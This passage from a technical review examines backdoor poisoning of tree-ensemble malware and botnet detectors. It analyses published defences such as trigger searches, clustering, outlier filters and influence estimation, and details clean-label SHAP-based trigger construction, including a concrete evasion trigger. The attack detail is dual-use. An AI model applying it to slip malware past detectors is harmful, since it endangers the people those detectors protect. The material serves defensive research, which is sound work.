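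The main weakness of this test is that it uses 50 triggered inputs. Neural Cleanse assumes a defender who has none, so the experiment shows only that a defender can work out the rule after catching the attacker using it. Huang et al. expect their recovery method to work on XGBoost too, because it needs only the finished trees, but they tested it on random forests.

### Why two classes defeat the outlier test

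Even a perfect search leaves the defender with a list of trigger sizes to interpret, and a malware or fraud detector gives a list of two. The anomaly index is then always about 0.67, as Qiu and colleagues proved, for a simple reason. If the sizes are s and a larger number u, the median lies halfway between them. Both are (u − s)/2 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is (u − s)/2 too, and

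```
anomaly index = ((u − s)/2) / (1.4826 × (u − s)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67
```

With two classes, the anomaly index is the same for trigger sizes of 1 and 2 as for 1 and 1,000, and it never reaches the threshold of 2. If the sizes are equal, which can easily happen when size is the number of columns changed, the formula divides zero by zero. With three classes, the index can exceed the threshold. For example, sizes of 1, 10 and 11 give the smallest trigger an index of about 6, although two clean classes are a poor basis for judging what is normal.

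Severi and colleagues therefore consider Neural Cleanse unsuitable for binary tasks such as malware detection. Its outlier test is unsuitable for these tasks, but a defender can replace the test and keep the search.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a replacement that examines each class separately. For each clean image, the method finds a small change that alters the predicted class, then applies the same change to other images from the original class. The expected transferability (ET) is the share of those other images whose predicted class also changes, averaged over the images used to find the changes. In a backdoored network, the smallest change for each image is probably close to the trigger, which works on all the others, while in a clean network each image tends to need its own change.

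For two random images of the same class, let P_both be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. Then

```
ET = ½ + ½ · (P_both − P_neither)
```

Xiang and colleagues argue that P_neither is usually above ½ in clean networks, which keeps ET below ½, while a backdoor makes P_both large and raises ET above ½. They therefore use ½ as the threshold for every dataset and network.

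They tested this on pairs of classes from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. The Neural Cleanse search detected 103 of 105 networks with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. Another search, designed for faint patterns added to the whole image, detected 136 of 145 backdoored networks with no false alarms. This is good evidence that having only two classes doesn't by itself prevent detection, at least for image networks.

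The threshold of ½ may not hold for trees, though. ET exceeds it even for the clean three-tree detector if the four kinds of malicious row (a, b and d all high, or any two of them high) are equally common. A row with all three high needs two columns changed, and the same change flips every other malicious row. A row with two high columns needs only one of them changed. Changing either column works, and each kind of malicious row, except the one with three high columns, flips under at least one of those two changes. ET is then ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ¾, or about 0.81. The planted tree raises it to 1.

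The clean ensemble's score is so high because setting a column to a low value works whatever the value was before. If the search measured exactly how far each value has to move, two rows would rarely need the same change. The backdoored ensemble still has the higher score in this example, so the measure might be useful with a different threshold.

A defender could set that threshold by measuring trigger sizes in models trained on trusted data. Xiang and colleagues found that even the plain mask size separated backdoored classes from clean ones fairly well within one dataset, but the right cutoff varied between datasets. They assume the defender can't train clean models for comparison. Boosted trees, however, often train quickly (the largest model of Lin and colleagues, with 5.5 million rows, took about three minutes), so a defender with enough trusted rows could train several.

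### Neural Cleanse on tabular data

Tajalli and colleagues published Neural Cleanse scores only for their neural networks (FT-Transformer, SAINT and TabNet), not for the XGBoost models they had backdoored. On the two-class tables, the clean networks scored between 0.67 and 0.69, and almost all the backdoored ones scored about the same, as the formula predicts. The small differences, and the one backdoored network that scored 0.37, must come from implementation details.

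The forest-cover table has seven classes, enough that the test could have worked. The three backdoored networks scored 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52, but a clean TabNet had the highest score, 1.91. Neural Cleanse therefore failed on this tabular data, though this result covers only one dataset and one attack.

No published study appears to have run a trigger search on a backdoored ensemble of boosted trees, so the search's detection and false-alarm rates on these models are unknown. *DOBEL* describes its method as the first specialised in detecting backdoors in ensemble learning, but that term covers any combination of models, including groups of neural networks.

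### Measuring a trigger's size in a table

All pixels of an image have the same scale, so the area of a patch is a reasonable measure of its size. A table may contain a person's age, their country and the amount of a payment, which have no common scale. Counting the columns a trigger changes avoids comparing years with euros, but it treats a tiny change in a payment the same as a change of country.

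Kantchelian and colleagues allow each column its own weight, and the solver then minimises the total weight of the changed columns. A defender could set each weight according to how hard the column is to change. An insurance customer can't easily fake their age, for example, so age would get a high weight. The search would then be more likely to find triggers that a real attacker could use. Choosing the weights requires knowledge of the application, and a wrong guess could give the planted trigger a high total weight.

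Some columns also change together, so the number of actions an attacker has to take would be a better measure than the number of columns. Tables often store a category such as country as one column per country, with a 1 in exactly one of them. Changing the country from France to Spain alters two columns but is a single choice. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to add a condition that allows only one 1 in such a group, which also prevents the solver from returning a customer who lives in two countries. In the network attack by Bachl and colleagues, changing the time-to-live value of one packet altered the mean, the standard deviation and the minimum or maximum.

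Tajalli and colleagues point out that no accepted measure exists for how noticeable a trigger is in a table. They suggest that a good measure should combine how much the trigger changes each column with how much it disrupts relationships between columns, such as the one between age and an illness that mostly affects the old. They don't specify a formula because these relationships differ from table to table.

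The choice matters for their own trigger, which can change every column slightly and so may be the largest possible trigger by column count. The search might still find a few columns that are enough to set off the backdoor, as it did with the oversized Trojan triggers in images, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### When one ordinary column is enough

Neural Cleanse assumes that a clean class needs a much larger pattern than an infected one. In tabular data, a single strong column can break this assumption. If the first tree in the invented detector added +3 or −3 instead of +1 or −1, column a alone would determine every prediction of the clean ensemble. Setting it to a low value would make the ensemble classify every malicious row as benign, with or without the planted tree. The highest margin would be 5, so the attacker's tree would have to add −6 instead of −4 for c alone to flip every malicious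 row. The natural trigger and the planted one would then both have size 1, and a planted trigger with 17 columns would look harmless because it is larger than the natural one.

The defender can learn more by listing all the small triggers instead of stopping at the first. A low value of a is common among benign rows, so the detector's reliance on it is unsurprising. A value of c between 0.4 and 0.6 hardly ever occurs in clean data, so a model trained only on clean data would be unlikely to attach a large negative score to it. Rarity is only a hint, however, because an attacker can also choose common values in an unusual combination.

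A stronger test would copy the calibrated search by Lukas and Kerschbaum, which looks for patterns that fool the suspect network but not a repaired copy. For trees, the defender could train a reference ensemble on trusted rows and then solve

```
minimise |S| over S and v,  subject to:
the suspect ensemble flips at least 99% of the rows, and
the reference ensemble flips at most 10% of them
```

where the 10% is an arbitrary choice. In the example with the strong first tree, setting a to a low value fools both ensembles, so the search rejects it and returns c.

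The reference ensemble has to resemble what an honest supplier would have built. Two clean ensembles can give different predictions for inputs with values that are rare in their training data, and they differ more if the trusted dataset is small or comes from a different year. Some of the triggers the search finds would then reflect only differences in the data. One could measure how often this happens by running the search on pairs of ensembles known to be clean.

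## Clustering the training data of a tree ensemble

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned rows without searching for the trigger. Activation clustering does this using the activations of a neural network's last hidden layer. A tree ensemble has no such layer, but the defender could instead use one of several other quantities that reflect how the ensemble reached its answer for each row.

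### What could replace the activations

The most obvious substitute is the leaf vector, because the leaves a row reaches completely determine its margin. The Hamming distance between two rows is then the number of trees in which they reach different leaves. Users of random forests have long compared examples this way. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) defines the proximity of two examples as the share of trees in which both reach the same leaf, and explains that it can reveal structure in data without using labels.

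One could also replace each leaf with the number it holds, which gives one output per tree. These outputs are the closest formal match to the activations of a network's last hidden layer, because a network scores a class with a weighted sum of those activations and an ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees. But a network learns its activations together, whereas boosting fits each tree to the errors of the earlier ones, so many of the later outputs are only small corrections.

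SHAP values split the same margin by column instead of by tree. Each value is the part of the margin credited to one column, and the values plus a constant add up to the whole margin.

The simplest option is to cluster the training data using only the raw columns that matter most to the prediction. The model only helps to choose these columns, and how it uses them does not affect the distances.

### A trigger in six of a hundred trees

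Suppose a malware detector has 100 trees and 6 of them test the trigger. Two rows that differ only in the trigger then reach different leaves in at most 6 trees, while two ordinary benign rows might easily do so in 40.

Suppose that 2% of the benign rows are poisoned, and that two clean rows have a 40% chance of reaching different leaves in any given tree. In each of the six trees, all poisoned rows reach the same leaf, which no clean row reaches. In the other 94 trees, poisoned rows are spread across the leaves like clean ones. On average, two clean rows then reach different leaves in 100 × 0.4 = 40 trees, two poisoned rows in 94 × 0.4 = 37.6, and a poisoned and a clean row in 37.6 + 6 = 43.6.

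Even if a clustering algorithm found exactly the right split, the average silhouette score would be about 0.08, which is within the range of 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The algorithm would probably find a different split anyway. If half of the benign programs were installers, and installers reached different leaves from other programs in 20 trees, that difference would be much larger than the one caused by the trigger.

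Using the trees' outputs can change the result. Suppose that a trigger leaf's value is 0.5 away from the values that clean rows get in the same tree, while all other leaves that differ are only 0.1 apart. The squared distance between two rows is the sum of the squared differences over all trees:

| | Two clean rows | Two poisoned rows | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves that differ | 40 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
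| Squared distance between tree outputs | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.88 |

The trigger now accounts for 1.5 of the 1.88, and the silhouette score of the correct split rises to about 0.54. Weighting helps because it ignores the many cases where two benign rows reach different leaves with almost the same value. But if the values of ordinary leaves also differed by 0.5, the score would fall to about 0.04, lower than without weights.

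A backdoor must change the margin, which limits how hard it can be to detect with this measure. If the trigger lowers a malicious row's margin by M through k trees, it moves the row's tree outputs by a squared distance of at least M²/k. In the example, M is 3 and k is 6, so the minimum is 1.5. If the same effect were spread over 60 trees, the minimum would be only 0.15.

SHAP values would combine the effects of such a scattered trigger if it used few columns. If 60 trees all test the same column, SHAP assigns the whole shift of 3 to that column, and the squared distance is 9. For a total shift of M and a trigger with m columns, the squared distance is at least about M²/m, provided that SHAP assigns the shift only to the trigger columns. With 17 columns, this minimum is 9/17, or about 0.5. Tree outputs should therefore suit triggers that affect few trees, and SHAP values should suit triggers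 with few columns.

However, these minimums apply to malware that the trigger disguises. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training rows are harmless programs, and a tree that tests another column before the trigger may send them down a different branch than the disguised malware.

### Leaf vectors and adversarial examples

A search of the preprint server arXiv for work on leaf indices, leaf embeddings and forest proximities found no test of leaf vectors on poisoned training data. The closest work uses leaf vectors to detect adversarial examples. The search did not cover clustering on SHAP values or on the outputs of single trees.

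Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, start from the observation that an ensemble has far more possible leaf vectors than training rows. On a housing table with 8 columns and about 20,600 rows, an XGBoost model with just eight trees had 385,214 possible leaf vectors. They suspected that adversarial examples exploit combinations of leaves that never occurred in training. Their score for a new input x is

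```
score(x) = smallest Hamming distance from the leaf vector of x
           to that of any reference row with the label predicted for x
```

The reference rows are training rows that the model classifies correctly. If the score is high, the model can return no prediction. Devos and colleagues tested this method on eight datasets with XGBoost, random forests and a type of forest trained to resist adversarial examples. They report that it detected adversarial examples better than the other methods they tried.

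The good result may not carry over to backdoors. An adversarial change must push a row towards leaves of the opposite class in enough trees to flip the sum, while a trigger may need only a few trees that learned to respond to it. Poisoned rows would also be among the reference rows, because the backdoored model classifies them correctly. A triggered input would then share its most unusual leaves with some of the reference rows. A defender could avoid this second problem by using trusted rows as the reference.

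### No source class to resemble

Clean-label poisoning also removes one of the reasons for expecting a separate cluster. Chen and colleagues attribute the separation to the features of the poison's source class. But a harmless program with a trigger has both the label and the features of a benign program, so only the trigger distinguishes it from other benign programs.

Tran and colleagues' explanation, that training amplifies the trigger's signal, could still apply. In a boosted ensemble, the amplification depends on how wrong the model still is about the poisoned rows. In the earlier example of deleting rows, a node had 100 rows, 10 of them poisoned and mislabelled. Each poisoned row had an error of 0.9, and a split that isolated them had a gain of 81.

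Suppose instead that the ten labels are correct and the model already gives these rows a benign probability of 0.9. Each error is 0.1, so the sum of the errors, G, is 1, while H, the sum of p(1 − p), is still 0.9. The gain of the same split is 1²/0.9 − 1²/9 = 1, which is 1/81 of its previous value, and a split on some ordinary column may well have a higher gain.

If the tree does choose it, the new leaf has less influence. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, give the usual formula for a leaf's value, which in this notation is

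```
leaf value = η · G / (H + λ)
```

where η is the learning rate and λ is a constant that keeps leaves with few rows from getting extreme values. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0, the leaf of mislabelled rows gets a value of 1.0 and the leaf of correctly labelled rows gets 0.11. The trigger should therefore be much harder to see in the outputs of the trees. It also has less power to flip a malicious file, so an attacker has to choose it carefully.

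### A clean-label attack on a malware detector

Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP values. Their main target was the LightGBM detector that comes with EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs. They used the first version of EMBER, which has 2,351 columns and a training set of 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious. The detector has 100 trees with 31 leaves each. Without an attack, it flags 1.1% of benign programs and misses 1.7% of malicious ones.

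The attacker first computes the SHAP values of a clean model on the data. A positive value means the column pushes the model towards "malicious", and a negative value means it pushes towards "benign". Severi and colleagues built three kinds of trigger from these values.

Two of them use the columns with the largest total of absolute SHAP values, the ones with the most influence on the model. They differ in the values they set. One takes the rarest value of each column, where few other rows compete with the poison. The other looks for a value v that is common but tells the model little, by minimising

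```
1/c_v + (sum of |SHAP value| over all rows in which the column equals v)
```

where c_v is the number of times v occurs. As written, this formula doesn't favour common values much. The first term is never more than 1, while the sum grows with every row that has the value. A value that occurs twice with SHAP values of 0.1 scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and one that occurs 10,000 times with SHAP values of 0.001 scores just over 10, so the formula picks the rare value.

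The attacker designs the third kind, the combined trigger, to resemble ordinary data. He picks the column that points most strongly towards "benign", then a value of that column that is both common and typical of benign programs. He discards all rows without that value and repeats the procedure on the rest, so the trigger's values all occur together in real programs. With up to 32 columns, hundreds or thousands of ordinary rows already match the whole trigger, whereas for the other two kinds no ordinary row matches after the first three or four columns.

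With 6,000 poisoned programs (1% of the training set) and 8-column triggers, the trigger with supposedly uninformative values disguised over 97% of the malware that a clean model detects. The trigger with rare values disguised 85%, and the combined trigger 76%. With 16 columns, all three disguised over 99.8%. Accuracy on ordinary programs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack. The attack was less effective against a neural network trained on the same data and generally needed larger triggers.

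The attacker doesn't need to know much about the model or the data. A trigger computed from 20% of the training set worked almost as well, and so did many triggers computed on a different type of model. The method also worked on a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. With a trigger of 30 columns and 1.5% poison, the forest recognised only 21% of the triggered malware on average.

These first EMBER results assume that the attacker can set any column. Most EMBER columns are hashed counts, which are very hard to control by editing a program, and many of the others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues found 17 columns they could set freely, including the file size, the timestamp and the number of URLs. One trigger consisted of a file size of 1,202,385 bytes, 279 URLs and 41 writable sections. They wrote a tool that adds such triggers to real programs and tried it on 100 harmless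 and 100 malicious ones. It succeeded on 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still behaved harmlessly in a test environment. Of the malicious programs, 47 received the trigger and still behaved maliciously.

Restricting the attacker to these 17 columns lowered the attack success rate considerably. With 1% poison, the rate was 44% for the uninformative values, 41% for the rare values and 17% for the combined trigger.

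### Three filters on 32 columns

Severi and colleagues tested three ways of removing the poison from these weaker attacks. They assumed that the defender has the poisoned training data and a small amount of clean data, and knows that the attacker will use important columns. All three methods work on the benign rows, reduced to the 32 most important columns.

The first method adapts activation clustering by replacing 2-means with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters from the data. Rows that share a trigger should form a dense region. Each cluster had to contain at least 3,000 rows. The defender then computes a silhouette score for each cluster and removes rows from it with a probability that depends on that score.

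The second method applies spectral signatures to the 32 columns and removes the 15% of rows with the highest scores. The third uses Isolation Forest, the outlier detector that Tajalli and colleagues also tried.

The table shows the results for LightGBM. The attack success rates are one minus the detector's published accuracy on triggered malware.

| Trigger | Success before | Method | Success after | Poisoned rows removed (of 6,000) | Benign rows removed |
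|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 40.7% | HDBSCAN | 25.8% | 3,825 | 102,251 |
| Rare values | 40.7% | Spectral signatures | 28.8% | 962 | 45,000 |
| Rare values | 40.7% | Isolation Forest | 0.8% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Uninformative values | 44.2% | HDBSCAN | 29.5% | 3,372 | 93,430 |
| Uninformative values | 44.2% | Spectral signatures | 33.2% | 961 | 44,999 |
| Uninformative values | 44.2% | Isolation Forest | 0.8% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
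| Combined | 16.8% | HDBSCAN | 15.7% | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Combined | 16.8% | Spectral signatures | 20.7% | 328 | 45,000 |
| Combined | 16.8% | Isolation Forest | 16.3% | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation Forest removed every poisoned row for the two simpler triggers, along with less than 4% of the 300,000 benign rows. Its success on both fits the suspicion that the formula for uninformative values often chooses rare ones. By default, the method builds each of its trees on only 256 rows, about five of which would be poisoned, so even a group of 6,000 similar rows can look like outliers. When Severi and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on all 2,351 columns, it found only about 1% of the poisoned rows.

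None of the methods worked against the combined trigger. HDBSCAN removed 27% of the poisoned rows but 38% of the benign ones, so deleting the same number of rows at random would have removed more of the poison. Spectral signatures removed 5% of the poisoned rows and 15% of the benign ones. Isolation Forest removed about 3% of each.

On the simpler triggers, HDBSCAN removed a larger share of the poisoned rows (56% to 64%) than of the benign rows (31% to 34%). Severi and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the variety of harmless software. Benign programs form dense regions that are hard to tell from a region created by an attacker.

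The results were similar for the neural network, which is not surprising because all three methods work on the columns of the data and don't use a representation from inside the model. Isolation Forest again removed all the poisoned rows for both simpler triggers, but only 175 for the combined trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether leaf vectors, tree outputs or SHAP values would have worked better.

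*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) later tested eight existing defences against backdoors in malware detectors, with similarly disappointing results. It proposes compressing the feature space before training, which made some of the failed defences effective.

### Scoring clusters by their loss

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) keep the clustering but change how the defender decides which clusters are poisoned. Their method also needs no clean data, which they consider expensive to obtain in security because experts have to check it.

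The defender first fits a decision tree to part of the data and uses it to rank the columns by importance. The clustering uses only the top columns, 4 for network traffic and 16 for malware. OPTICS, another algorithm that finds dense regions, then divides the benign rows into clusters, often several hundred. The malicious rows don't need clustering because a clean-label attacker poisons only benign ones.

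The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean, since an attacker will want to add as few rows as possible. The rest of the procedure is a loop:

1. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious rows.
2. Compute the model's average loss on each remaining cluster.
3. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set.
4. Train a new model and repeat.

A low loss means the model already classifies the cluster confidently as benign. Poisoned clusters should have a high loss and be among the last added to the training data. In an example from network traffic, one poisoned cluster kept a high loss whichever clean cluster was added, and the loss fell only when the model trained on the poisoned cluster itself. Testing every cluster this way would require training hundreds of models, whereas the loop trains about 16 to include 80% of the clusters, which is a modest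 amount of computation for boosted trees.

This resembles exclusionary reclassification, which also tests a group of rows on a model that was not trained on them. But it only requires a poisoned row to look less typically benign than the rest, so the model doesn't have to recognise another class.

The defender can stop after adding 80% of the clusters and treat the rest as suspicious. Alternatively, she can measure how much each cluster's loss falls once the model has trained on it, and flag clusters with an unusually sharp fall. She then either deletes the suspicious clusters (filtering) or patches them. Patching keeps the rows but replaces the values in their most important columns with values drawn at random from the rows accepted as clean.

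### Results on network traffic

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues first tested boosted trees that detect a botnet in CTU-13, a public dataset of network traffic. Each row summarises 30 seconds of connections in 1,152 columns. The table shows the averages over ten runs when the defender stopped at 80% of the clusters:

| Poisoned share | Success, no defence | Success, filtering | Success, patching | F1, filtering | F1, patching |
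|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Filtering removed nearly all the poison. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues write that patching generally gives a higher F1 score, but in their results it does so only at 0.1% and 2% poison. Its average F1 score is about one point higher because filtering did badly in those two cases. Patching did lower the false alarm rate in four of the five cases.

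Flagging clusters by how much their loss falls deletes much less clean data. When this method was used with filtering, the F1 score was about 97% for every amount of poison, but the attack still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time when at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned. A defender would have to choose between keeping the detector accurate and protecting it from the attack.

A stealthier version of the attack generates the rest of the poisoned traffic from a statistical model of normal traffic, so that it fits the trigger. Between 31% and 65% of this poison was in the accepted 80% of clusters. This version was also weaker, succeeding 30% to 62% of the time without a defence.

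The loss of data degraded the boosted trees less than it degraded a neural network trained on the same traffic. When the defender kept 80% of the clusters, the network's F1 score was between 46% and 65%.

### Results on malware

The malware experiments used a random tenth of EMBER, about 60,000 programs, and the LightGBM detector. Here the loss-based rule worked better than the fixed limit of 80%. The table shows its results, with the two simpler triggers averaged together:

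| Trigger | Poisoned share | Success, no defence | Success, filtering | Success, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler triggers | 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| Simpler triggers | 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
| Simpler triggers | 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| Combined | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Combined | 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Combined | 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |

With 4% poison, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 7.0% for the simpler triggers and from 49.0% to 1.5% for the combined one. The remaining success rate hardly depends on the amount of poison, so it may come mostly from the trigger's effect on an unpoisoned model rather than from poison that the filter missed.

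This result on the combined trigger is much better than any of the three earlier filters achieved, but the experiments are not directly comparable because the later ones used a smaller training set and only two random seeds.

Patching raised the combined attack's success rate from 9.1% to 36.0% at 1% poison. One possible reason is that patching creates rows with random combinations of important values, all labelled "benign". A detector trained on these rows may learn to classify unusual combinations as benign, which would help malware with a trigger. Patching did have a lower false alarm rate than filtering, about 1.7% compared with 2.1%, which matters a great deal to security companies.

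Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the method could build the trigger partly from unimportant columns. The poison would then be less likely to cluster in the few columns that the defender examines, although the attack would probably work less often. They did not test this. Their experiments cover only attacks that members of the group had designed, and they chose the limit of 80% because it worked well in practice.

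### Tracing a prediction to training rows

Influence estimation can be used to look for harmful rows without clustering. It measures how much each training row affects a given prediction. If an analyst catches a malicious file that the detector missed, the training rows that lowered the file's score the most are natural candidates.

The most direct measure is leave-one-out, in which the defender removes one row, retrains the model and records how the loss on the chosen prediction changes. A large table would require retraining the model far too many times, so most methods for boosted trees assume that removing a row changes only the leaf values, not the splits. LeafRefit recalculates those values exactly, and LeafInfluence approximates the result with derivatives.

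Brophy and colleagues added BoostIn, which adapts a neural network method that follows a row's influence through the whole training process. They compared eight methods on 22 datasets and four boosting libraries by removing or relabelling the rows each method ranked highest and retraining the model. BoostIn did as well as the existing methods or better, and was more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence.

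Leave-one-out reliably found the single most influential row but did poorly at finding the most influential group. Brophy and colleagues observed that removing even one row often changes the trees' structure in small but significant ways. The group matters most for backdoors, because when one poisoned row is removed, the others can make up for it.

The leaf formula shows how this can happen. A leaf that contains only the ten mislabelled rows from the earlier example, with G = 9, H = 0.9 and λ = 0, has the value η × 9/0.9 = 10η. Without one of the rows, the value is η × 8.1/0.81, which is still 10η. Each row appears to have no influence on the leaf, although removing all ten would remove the leaf. With λ = 1, removing one row lowers the value only from 4.7η to 4.5η. The problem is smaller if the leaf also contains clean rows, because removing a poisoned row then changes the ratio of G to H.

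Without a caught file, the defender has no suspicious prediction to start from. Brophy and colleagues mention that models often memorise mislabelled rows, which then show abnormal influence scores, so a defender could look for such scores across the training set. Clean-label poison is less likely to stand out this way, since the model can fit a correctly labelled benign program without memorising it.

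A defender could instead calculate how much the training rows influence one another and look for a group whose members support each other unusually strongly. This would adapt the idea of Khaddaj and colleagues, who looked for the strongest feature in image data, and give a tree ensemble another substitute for activations. The 300,000 benign rows in EMBER form about 45 billion pairs, so the defender would have to work with a sample. If 1% of the whole training set were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 rows labeled benign would still contain about 200 poisoned ones.
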